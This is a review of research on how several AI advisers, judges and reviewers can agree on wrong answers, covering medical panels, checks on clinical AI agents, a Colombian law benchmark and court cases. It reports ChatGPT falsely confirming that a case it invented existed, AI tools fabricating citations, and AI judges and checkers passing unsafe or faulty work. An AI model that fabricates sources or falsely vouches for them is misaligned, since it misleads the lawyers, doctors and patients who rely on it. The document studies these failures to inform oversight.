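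In the panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time, but about 95% of votes have at least two advisers on each side. A user who took every such split as a sign of failure would nearly always distrust a good panel. Being somewhat less confident is reasonable when the vote is close, since an eight-to-six majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

A unanimous panel can deserve less trust than it seems to. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. If nine independent advisers with the same average accuracy, 67.5%, chose between two options and split six to three, the majority would be right about as often. A user who saw only the votes would probably trust the unanimous panel much more, but this is a guess. Sasahara and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test how users react.

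### When several AI advisers agree

Few experiments have varied how many AI advisers agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) did so with 260 crowdworkers. Each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants first gave their own answer, then read advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI's prediction came from a simple decision tree that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the accompanying explanation.

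Three advisers improved final answers on income and dating by 3 to 4 percentage points over one, and five were no better than three. How people used the advice depended much more on whether the advisers agreed than on how many there were. The table compares people who had one adviser with people who had three.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept a right answer when** | | | |
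| the only AI was wrong | 49% | 73% | 56% |
| two of three AIs were wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| all three AIs were wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| **Switched to the right answer when** | | | |
| the only AI was right | 59% | 36% | 42% |
| two of three AIs were right | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| all three AIs were right | 90% | 54% | 59% |

Unanimous advice persuaded people whether it was right or wrong, and it made them more confident. Split advice from three AIs made them less confident. When one of five AIs dissented, people who had first disagreed with the majority were less likely to switch to its answer. The rate fell from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The evidence that dissent among five AIs helps people keep right answers is weaker. In the income task, people kept 68% of their right answers when three of the five AIs were wrong, compared with 20% when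 all five were. The other differences between five-AI panels in how often people kept right answers, including the effect of a single dissenter, could be due to chance.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because these panels were more accurate than split ones. But the decision trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so they were not separate sources of evidence. The effect of agreement itself may also be smaller than the table suggests. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random, so the profiles that all three trees got wrong may also have been especially misleading to people, who would then have given up their right answers more easily.

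Tsuchiya and Baba also describe an earlier study of opinions on social issues, in which people treated AIs as mere tools and did not take their agreement as a sign of reliability. Such questions have no correct answer to check against, which may explain the difference. Neither study tested professionals in their own field, so the effect of a unanimous AI panel on doctors or lawyers has to be inferred mainly from studies with a single AI adviser.

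### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial of this kind in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, and gave the other half recommendations without errors.

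Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases in which the doctor's leading diagnosis was right was 18.3 points lower with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice did harm only in the three cases with errors, the loss on those was about twice as large. The harm occurred even though only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

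The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Part of the 14-point difference may come from the AI helping the other doctors. Other studies did measure unaided performance. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. On eight X-rays of patients without the disease, they gave a false alarm 51.4% of the time without AI, and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time when an AI result wrongly marked the image as abnormal.

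Wrong advice can also increase confidence, even when it comes from only one AI adviser. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners saw fictitious AI results about skin lesions. When the results were wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

Experience doesn't reliably protect doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3%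 and 45.5%. But Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians and found that wrong AI advice led clinicians to abandon enough right diagnoses to cancel most of the benefit of good advice, and that the problem was worse among the most experienced.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used several models to warn doctors about another model's advice. The 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families and shown with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4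 to 13.9). The trial did not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, or vary how far the three models agreed. The result suggests that a panel of models can help when it flags an answer as doubtful instead of endorsing it.

### When the AI repeats the doctor's mistake

When an AI makes the same mistake as a doctor, it gives the doctor no reason to look again, whereas even a mistaken disagreement would. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2025) call this false confirmation in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*. They were responding to a dispute among ethicists. Kempt and Nagel had argued that an AI can provide a second opinion unless its opinion differs significantly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand wanted a second human opinion whether or not the AI agreed.

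The dispute depends largely on how often the doctor and the AI are wrong together. If another doctor checks only the cases on which they disagree, that doctor will miss every shared mistake on a yes-or-no diagnosis. With the 10% error rates and 0.4 correlation in the earlier two-reviewer example, the check would miss 46% of the first doctor's mistakes.

In Rosenbacke's own experiment, 11 doctors made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with its explanation as well. More than two-thirds of all errors were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a doctor's mistake. In interviews, the doctors appeared to trust the AI blindly when it agreed with them. They had made these mistakes before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI did not introduce them. Its agreement may have kept doctors from correcting some of them, but the experiment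 did not measure this.

Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), offers some further evidence from 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. They often changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed but rarely when it agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong. Even the best-performing dermatologists did not reliably notice when they and the AI had made the same error.

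Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that doctors reach their own diagnosis before consulting an AI. This at least keeps a record of the doctor's independent opinion, but it may not stop the doctor from following wrong advice. The doctors in the ear-infection experiment and Tsuchiya and Baba's crowdworkers all answered before seeing the advice, and both groups still followed wrong advice. Neither experiment included people who saw the advice first, so the benefit of answering first is unclear.

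### Reviewers who check an AI judge's findings

In many workplaces, AI judges flag possible problems and people accept or reject each finding. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied this at a company that generates video advertisements. Five employees reviewed 120 advertisements containing 562 scenes. They accepted 75% of the AI judge's findings that a scene showed the product incorrectly. On a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, 46% of the judge's flags were correct.

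The two figures come from different advertisements, so they don't show that reviewers accepted many false findings. A judge's flags are right more often when more scenes have defects, and this judge flagged 70% of scenes in the review compared with 47% in the labelled set. On the labelled scenes, it caught an estimated 90% of defects and wrongly flagged about a third of sound scenes. If those rates also held in the review, about four-fifths of its flags there were right, and accepting 75% would have been reasonable.

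The reviewers also didn't accept everything. They rejected 153 of the 187 flags from a different judge, which checked pronunciation.

Hiding the judges' findings from reviewers gives a better measure of how much the findings influence them. On 60 of the advertisements, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the findings. Two reviewers who later saw the same advertisements without the findings marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of the two had reviewed the advertisements both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

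Some of the extra marks were probably real defects that people miss on their own. Without the findings, the reviewer who had seen the advertisements both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements but only 12% in the last 20, as the median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the rate stayed between 50% and 61%. But these scenes had no independent labels, so Agarwaal and colleagues could not tell how many extra marks were right and how many came from trusting the judge too much.

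The judge's findings may also have made the human reviewers agree with each other. In scenes that more than one reviewer saw, 26 of the 29 problems marked on products the judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer. On products the judge had flagged, only 30 of 260 were. Flagged defects may simply have been easier to see. But when several people confirm a finding after reading it on the same screen, their agreement partly repeats the judge's opinion, much as the averages in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment repeated the first computer's estimate.

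## Panels of AI reviewers in medicine

Hospitals discuss difficult cases at conferences, where a radiologist, a pathologist, a surgeon and others each give an opinion before the group decides on a diagnosis or treatment. Several research groups have built AI systems that imitate these meetings.

In MedAgents, a typical example, one model reads the case and decides which specialties to invite. Models playing those specialists analyse the case separately, and another model, acting as chair, combines their analyses into one report. The specialists then review the report and say whether they agree. The rounds continue until they all agree or reach the maximum number of rounds. A final decision-maker then gives the answer.

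Other systems change parts of this procedure. ReConcile has no chair; its members read each other's answers, revise their own, and then take a vote weighted by confidence. In HealthcareAgent, one model analyses the case and others check the analysis for ethical problems, emergency risks and medical errors. MDAgents gives easy questions to a single model and sends the hardest through several teams in turn.

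Human specialists differ in training and experience, so they tend to find different things hard. In the largest study of these systems, the same model played every role in a given conference, so the "radiologist" differed from the "surgeon" only in its instructions.

### An audit of 14,400 cases

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) began with 3,600 discussion logs from six systems. GPT-5.2 described the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts merged its descriptions into ten types of failure. Experts then read another 360 logs and found no failures outside those ten types.

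To measure how common the failures were, Zhu and colleagues ran all six systems on 100 questions from each of six medical tests, using four models in turn. Three tests had written questions and three had medical images. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, audited predetermined steps of each discussion without affecting it. To check this auditor, clinicians judged 400 of those steps. For each type of failure, they saw 20 steps the auditor had flagged and 20 it had not.

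| Failure | Share of cases | Flags that clinicians upheld (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a fact or an image | 16.63% | 13 |
| Ignores the image or avoids the question | 4.59% | 17 |
| Invites the wrong specialties | 22.71% | 19 |
| "Specialist" reasons only in general terms | 42.73% | 12 |
| Repeats initial views during discussion | 98.42% | 17 |
| Leaves conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
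| Wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 |
| Trusts a role or a style of writing over the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% | 13 |
| Overlooks contradictions between the reasons for an answer | 5.48% | 17 |
| Changes its conclusion between rounds without new information | 18.53% | 16 |

The figure for specialties includes only systems that choose specialties for each case, and the last row includes only cases in which the auditor could compare conclusions across rounds.

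The 98.42% figure is the share of cases in which repetition occurred at least once. Of the individual steps audited, 86.89% were repetitions. Repetition isn't always a mistake, since a reviewer who was right the first time may have nothing to add. But it does mean that reviewers rarely took a fresh look at the evidence in later rounds, though they were capable of it. In one discussion of a study of helicopter crews, a reviewer pointed out that, with only 30 attempts at placing a breathing tube, the two that had gone into the gullet could not be dismissed.

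In one pathology case, a false observation misled a whole group. One model chose the right answer, A, but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and concluded that the photograph showed an operation. A vote at that point would have counted its answer as correct. Instead, the group built on the imaginary operation in its discussion and unanimously chose B, which was wrong. More discussion would probably not have helped unless someone had looked at the image again.

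Unanimity can also hide disagreement about the reasons. In another case, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The chair treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

The chair's choices were just as unreliable when the specialists disagreed openly. For one pelvic CT scan, two specialists still favoured answer A in the second round, but the chair chose B because the "radiologist" did. All the specialists were the same model, so the chair had less reason to defer to the "radiologist" about a scan than a hospital team would have to defer to a real one. In another case, the "radiologist" correctly saw enlarged ventricles, but the chair sided with two colleagues who thought they looked normal. The 5.11% figure for overridden minorities is a share of all cases, including those with no correct minority to override, so it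 understates how often a correct minority loses when there is one.

Authority bias appeared in 35.30% of the chair's 4,802 first reports, 63.23% of its 310 second reports and 68.75% of its 96 third reports. The later counts are smaller because most groups had already agreed by then. These figures don't show whether the chair becomes more deferential as a discussion goes on or defers more in the disputed cases that last that long.

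### How far to trust the auditor

On average, the auditor caught 96.5% of the failures that clinicians found (its sensitivity) and passed 80.8% of the sound steps (its specificity). The clinicians rejected 48 of its 200 flags, including 7 of the 20 flags for authority bias. If that 7-in-20 rate held throughout, the share for first reports would be about 23% instead of 35%.

The sensitivity is probably too high for rare failures, because the auditor had flagged half of the steps in the sample. It flagged overlooked contradictions in fewer than 5% of all the steps it checked for them, and clinicians found one it had missed among 20 unflagged steps. If it missed them at that rate across all unflagged steps, it would catch fewer than half of them, but a single miss is very weak evidence.

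Gemini 3 Flash was both the auditor and one of the models under audit. At the first reading of an image question, it flagged a misreading in 3.6% of checks when Gemini played the doctors and in 21.9% when GLM-4.6V did. Yet the two models were about equally accurate on these questions when they worked alone, with 245 right answers each. Gemini may misread images less often, or it may fail to notice misreadings that it would make itself.

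The accuracy results don't depend on the auditor. Across all the questions, a single model was right 73.7% of the time and the six systems between 70.2% and 74.3%. Individual results varied more. ColaCare raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 33% to 41% on expert-level questions, while HealthcareAgent lowered Qwen-3 from 76% to 62% on questions about research papers. Overall, the conferences used many more model calls and gained almost no accuracy, although panels of different models might do better.

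### Agreement before any discussion

Many questions never reach a discussion because the first votes all agree. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines a system that puts each question to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times. The system stops if all eight answers match. Otherwise, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

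All eight votes are therefore samples from one small model. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent with itself, but does not directly measure how often different models agree on a wrong answer.

| Test | Questions with eight matching first answers | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
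| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, the model was unanimously wrong on 100 of 746 questions, though faulty answer keys may explain some of these errors. On MedXpertQA, it did little better than guessing but gave the same answer all eight times on more than a quarter of the questions. A user who sees only the votes can't tell which of these two kinds of question the model was answering. The error rate among unanimous answers also depends on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a similarly sized model built for medical reasoning, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers.

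Answers that took longer to agree on were wrong more often. The error rate on MedQA rose from 13.4% for questions settled at once to 58.2% for those settled in the fourth round. Harder questions take longer, but the system also pushes the model to agree. From the second round on, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers and an instruction to respond "towards lower entropy", meaning with less uncertainty.

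### Testing an agreement with counter-evidence

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model would keep its unanimous answers when given opposing evidence. The model wrote search queries for anything that might contradict its answer, such as known exceptions or updated guidelines, and the system retrieved up to eight documents. The model answered eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The researchers told it that a devil's advocate wanted it to re-examine its answer, but that it should change the answer only if the evidence warranted it. They counted a unanimous answer as "flipped" if most of the new answers no longer supported it.

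Agreements on a wrong answer flipped 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% for agreements on a correct answer. Three control conditions on MedQA show what caused the difference.

| What the model received | Wrong agreements that flipped | Right agreements that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's-advocate instruction and counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Devil's-advocate instruction alone | 0% | 0% |
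| Devil's-advocate instruction and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral instruction and counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

Telling the model to challenge its answer changed none of the 746 verdicts. Nearly all the difference came from the documents, so adding a designated critic to a panel may help little unless the critic brings new evidence.

Even with the documents, the test misses most errors. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong unanimous answers flipped, along with about 27 of the 646 right ones. Discarding every answer that flipped would lower the error rate among unanimous answers only from 13.4% to about 12.2%.

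Wang and colleagues therefore built a finer score that combines how many of the eight new answers kept the original choice with how far the eight original explanations support one another. They reasoned that a model that has learned the answer should cite the same mechanism each time, while one that hasn't will produce a new justification for each vote. A widely repeated medical myth could defeat this check, because the model could give the same wrong answer and the same explanation all eight times. On MedQA, the combined score ranked agreement on a right answer above agreement on a wrong one 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

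### A certified rule for declining to answer

The score needs a cut-off below which the system declines to answer and passes the question to a clinician. Wang and colleagues choose it with a statistical guarantee. A hospital first sets the highest error rate it will accept, α, and collects calibration questions with known answers. It then tries 20 cut-offs, from one that answers nearly everything to one that answers only the top-scoring 5%. If n calibration questions score above a cut-off and E of those answers are wrong, it calculates

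p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E)

Here, p is the probability of seeing E errors or fewer if the true error rate were α. A small p means the true rate is very probably lower than α. The system chooses the cut-off that lets it answer the most questions while keeping p small enough.

The calculation runs separately for questions settled at once and those settled later, and the system always declines questions on which the votes never agree. Testing 20 cut-offs in each of the two groups gives 40 chances for one to pass by luck, so p must be no more than 0.05/40, or 0.00125. If the hospital accepts 15% errors and 200 calibration questions score above a cut-off, that cut-off passes only if at most 15 of the 200 answers (7.5%) are wrong.

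With a 15% limit on MedQA, the system answered 55.3% of the questions on which its reviewers agreed at once, or about a third of the whole test, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Answering every such question would have given an error rate of 13.4%, so withholding 45% of the unanimous answers removed nearly two-thirds of the errors. With the calibration set enlarged to 875 questions, the system could answer 89.2% of the unanimous questions under the same limit, or 21.9% under a 10% limit.

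The guarantee holds with 95% confidence even if the score is poor, because a poor score only makes the system decline to answer more often. But it assumes that the calibration questions and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A hospital that calibrated on exam questions and then used the system on patients would break this assumption, and so would one whose mix of patients changed. The limit applies to the average error rate over all answered questions, so the rate for a particular disease can exceed it. When Wang and colleagues pooled the calibration questions from two tests with different error rates, no cut-off passed.

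Other models also need their own calibration. When given counter-evidence, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 54.2% of its wrong agreements, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

### Whether doctors and models fail on the same patients

A model that checks a doctor's diagnosis helps only if it is right in the cases the doctor gets wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that every hospital measure this on its own cases before adopting a model. Doctors record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's. A fixed version of the model works from the same information, and evaluators compare both with a reference standard. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

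Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the doctor is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The doctor's error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. The overlap in the example is 2.1 times as large. They suggest that a hospital might reject any model whose overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent figure, which would exclude the model in this example.

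That threshold looks too strict as a measure of usefulness. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases the doctor gets wrong, and the error correlation φ is only 0.10, compared with an average of 0.39 among Kohli's nine AI judges. The threshold is also hard to test. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

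Existing evidence suggests that doctors and models make some of the same errors, though models share more errors with each other. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and others of 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. They also cite a 2024 study of screening mammograms by Jiang and others, which found that lesions that were hard for radiologists to diagnose were also hard for AI. An AI reader can still catch some cancers that a radiologist misses, but it is likely to help least with the difficult cases, where a second reader is most needed.

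Errors that were independent in an audit may become correlated in daily use. In 58 cases from a randomized trial by Everett and others, the model's list included every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when the model answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The trial of flawed ChatGPT advice showed that doctors also follow models. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with doctors using the model, and to send disagreements to a second doctor who has seen neither answer. They knew of no hospital that had published the four counts for its own cases.

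### Checking what an AI system has done

Some clinical AI systems now order tests and drugs as well as answer questions, and developers use AI judges to check these actions. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 runs on tasks in a simulated hospital record, all known to be correct. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory test. Six openly available models judged the originals and the copies separately.

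The table shows how well the judges did when told to check every step. The middle column covers errors that left the final answer unchanged. It gives the share of faulty runs the judges flagged minus the share of the matching correct runs they flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero.

| What the judges saw | Difference in flags, faulty minus correct | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
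| Final answer only | −1 point | 54% |
| Answer and actions | 46 points | 39% |
| Answer, actions and the record's replies | 81 points | 7% |
| All of these and the system's reasoning | 81 points | 6% |

If an AI system skips a blood test but gives the same final answer it would have given with the test, a judge who sees only the answer can't tell that the test was skipped. Adding more judges doesn't help if they also see only the answer.

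Showing the judges the system's reasoning didn't help overall and made them 18 points worse at noticing misreported clinical values, perhaps because the reasoning repeated the false value. MedGemma, which is medically trained, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory test. AI judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record together caught 97% of the planted errors. The 97% figure is probably the best case, because the checker's rules cover many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri planted. Rules also set the severity of each error, and no clinician reviewed those ratings.

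*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination that could block errors before they reached the record. Six AI agents wrote summaries and follow-up entries for invented radiology cases. Many cases included a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

In one case, a CT scan had revealed a blood clot in the lungs, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctors. An older X-ray report noted that staff had phoned the doctors about a different finding. One agent listed that finding in the CT summary as already communicated, which could have suggested that someone had reported the clot too. A fixed rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination.

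With only basic permission controls, 19.4% of runs contained a high-severity error. Adding 11 rules lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and adding an AI checker lowered it to 13.2%. Most of the remaining errors were not due to missing information. Agents opened a misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of their false statements cited it. The checker could read the same document, so it could make the same misjudgement. About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but the agents could revise their entries, and Eminovic and colleagues found no detectable fall in the number of tasks completed correctly.

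In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for errors in 28 recently updated German-language cancer guidelines, and GPT o4-mini-high filtered its findings. The researchers then verified the flagged errors by hand. The process found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, such as typing mistakes. It also found several errors that mattered clinically, including invalid scoring formulas and incorrect definitions of cancer stages.

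This is the most practical result of the three because the errors were real ones in published guidelines. But GPT started from Gemini's list, so the study can't show what either model would have found alone, and the number of errors both missed is unknown. GPT was also not clearly the more reliable reader. When both models drafted a guideline update in another part of the study, GPT made 62 errors and Gemini made 36, and GPT invented 12 studies. The final human check may have contributed as much as the second model.

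### No measured effect on patients

Agreement between AI judges is also a poor substitute for a doctor's view of what is safe. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine. Panels of different models agreed with doctors no more closely than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the doctors. When the judges had to give a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe.

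AI reviewers are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. If an AI scribe leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, several judges may all pass the note. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review the cases on which reviewers disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

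None of these studies followed patients whose care depended on a panel of AI reviewers. Zhu et al. and Wang et al. used multiple-choice questions, Ghafouri and Eminovic et al. used simulated records, and Knauer et al. did not check whether the guideline errors affected anyone's treatment. The results show that false consensus is common in tests. They do not show how often it delays a diagnosis or leads to the wrong drug, or how often a panel prevents such harm.

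A trial could compare doctors who use one model with doctors who use several, and count missed diagnoses and injuries as well as correct answers. It would have to be large because, as Amoei and colleagues calculate, a serious harm that affects 1% of cases would occur only about ten times in 1,000 cases.

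## Checking legal work with several AI systems

Lawyers also ask one AI system to check another's work, and several have had to explain to a judge why the check failed. Court records show the consequences of such failures, but not how often they happen. A benchmark of Colombian law better indicates how much a lawyer could gain by polling several models.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions, most of which came from law students and the project's own legal team. The models answered from memory, without web access. They chose one of four options on 305 of the questions.

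| | Questions right (of 305) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 models | 300 | 98.4% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 276 | 90.5% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 257 | 84.3% |
| Average model | 227 | 74.6% |
| Weakest model (Command R) | 176 | 57.7% |

The vote did worse than the best model, which Manrique and colleagues attribute to shared errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The counting method may inflate this figure. If the figure is the share of mistaken models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

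The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the average model. But if the models' errors had been independent, it would have been right on more than 98% of the questions.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't help a lawyer who can't tell which one. If nine models choose A, four choose B and two choose C, the lawyer still has to decide among the three answers. If fifteen people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so Manrique and colleagues read too much into the figure when they write that the collective "knows" the answer.

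The vote was also a hard test for a panel, because every model's vote counted equally and six of the models were right less than 71% of the time. Even when the four strongest models were all right, they would have been outvoted if eight of the other 11 had chosen the same wrong option. A lawyer would more likely consult only a few leading models, but the study reports no vote among just the top four, which each scored between 85.6% and 90.5%. Such a panel might gain less from voting than its members' accuracy suggests, because stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes.

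For Colombian law, a lawyer would do better to use Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first in the benchmark, than to poll all 15 models. Its lead over each of the others was statistically significant, and the ranking was much the same across the ten areas of law. In a legal system without such a benchmark, a lawyer wouldn't know which model to choose.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions themselves. All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. In two of these, the right answer was "both" or "none". Another required a document that the models did not have, and the last two were ambiguous or depended on contested doctrine. A sixth question, which only one model got right, concerned a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. In practice, the models in a panel may all miss the same recent change in the law if they answer from memory.

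### When another AI did the checking

In the best-known court case, a lawyer used ChatGPT to check ChatGPT's own work. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

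Schwartz's first account suggested that he had relied on the chatbot's assurance that the case was real when he made the filing. He later said that he had asked the chatbot only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. The exchange therefore shows that a chatbot may wrongly confirm a case it made up, but not that this reassurance led to the filing.

In later cases, lawyers checked one AI system's work with another. Glasswings' *WA lawyer referred to regulator after preparing documents with AI-generated citations* (2025) reports that a lawyer in an Australian immigration case filed submissions citing four cases that did not exist. He had used Anthropic's Claude for research and then Microsoft Copilot to check the submissions. The judge ordered him to pay the government's costs of A$8,371.30 and referred him to the state regulator.

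In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the lawyer Amir Mostafavi told the California Court of Appeal that he had drafted his briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run them through other AI platforms to look for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fake. The court ordered him to pay $10,000 and to give his client a copy of the opinion, and had another copy sent to the State Bar.

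The opinion lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as tools Mostafavi relied on but doesn't specify which did the checking. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon (2025), the managing attorney of the appellate district that decided the case, writes that Claude, Gemini and Grok did, and that the systems "amplified each other's fabrications". The opinion doesn't establish this, because it doesn't record what Mostafavi asked the checkers to look for or what they replied. They may have corrected only the language, or raised objections that he ignored. The opposing lawyers missed the fake quotations too, and apparently learned of them only when the court raised the matter.

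In August 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, told Judge Failla under oath that he had run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally put the brief through AI again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. A co-defendant's lawyer found at least 13 citations to cases that did not exist and eight to real cases that did not contain the words quoted from them.

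Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla found this explanation incoherent. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them. He had made further citation errors in two later filings, and in February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client. Because she disbelieved much of his account, the case is weak evidence about how well three rounds of AI review work.

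These cases cannot show how often AI checks fail, because judges don't hear about the fake citations that a check catches before the lawyer files the brief.

### Whether a citation exists and whether it supports the argument

A lawyer can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a database, but has to compare the name as well as the number. The number ChatGPT gave for *Varghese* leads to a page of *J.D. v. Azar*, a real and unrelated decision. Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought ChatGPT's cases might be unpublished or hard to access.

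Limited access to legal databases can be an obstacle to checking citations. In Law360's *NY Judge Wants Atty To Explain Bogus AI Citations*, Feldman said that only people with access to Westlaw or Lexis could verify Westlaw citations. He later told the court that he could use both at a bar association library but had not had time to go.

A model that consults no source can't confirm that a cited case exists. It can judge only whether the names are plausible, the volume number fits the year, and the court hears such cases. An invented citation usually passes, because the model that wrote it had learned the same patterns as the checker. The checker may not recognise the case, but that doesn't prove the case was invented, since it won't recognise many obscure real cases either.

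Suppose a brief cites 60 cases and 14 are fake, as Feldman counted in his own brief. Suppose also that a checking model recognises 60% of the real ones. If it flags every case it doesn't recognise, it flags all 14 fakes and about 18 real cases, so the lawyer has 32 to look up. If it approves every case that looks right, it approves all 60, because the fakes look right too. Adding more models helps little if they all recognise the same cases, mostly the famous ones.

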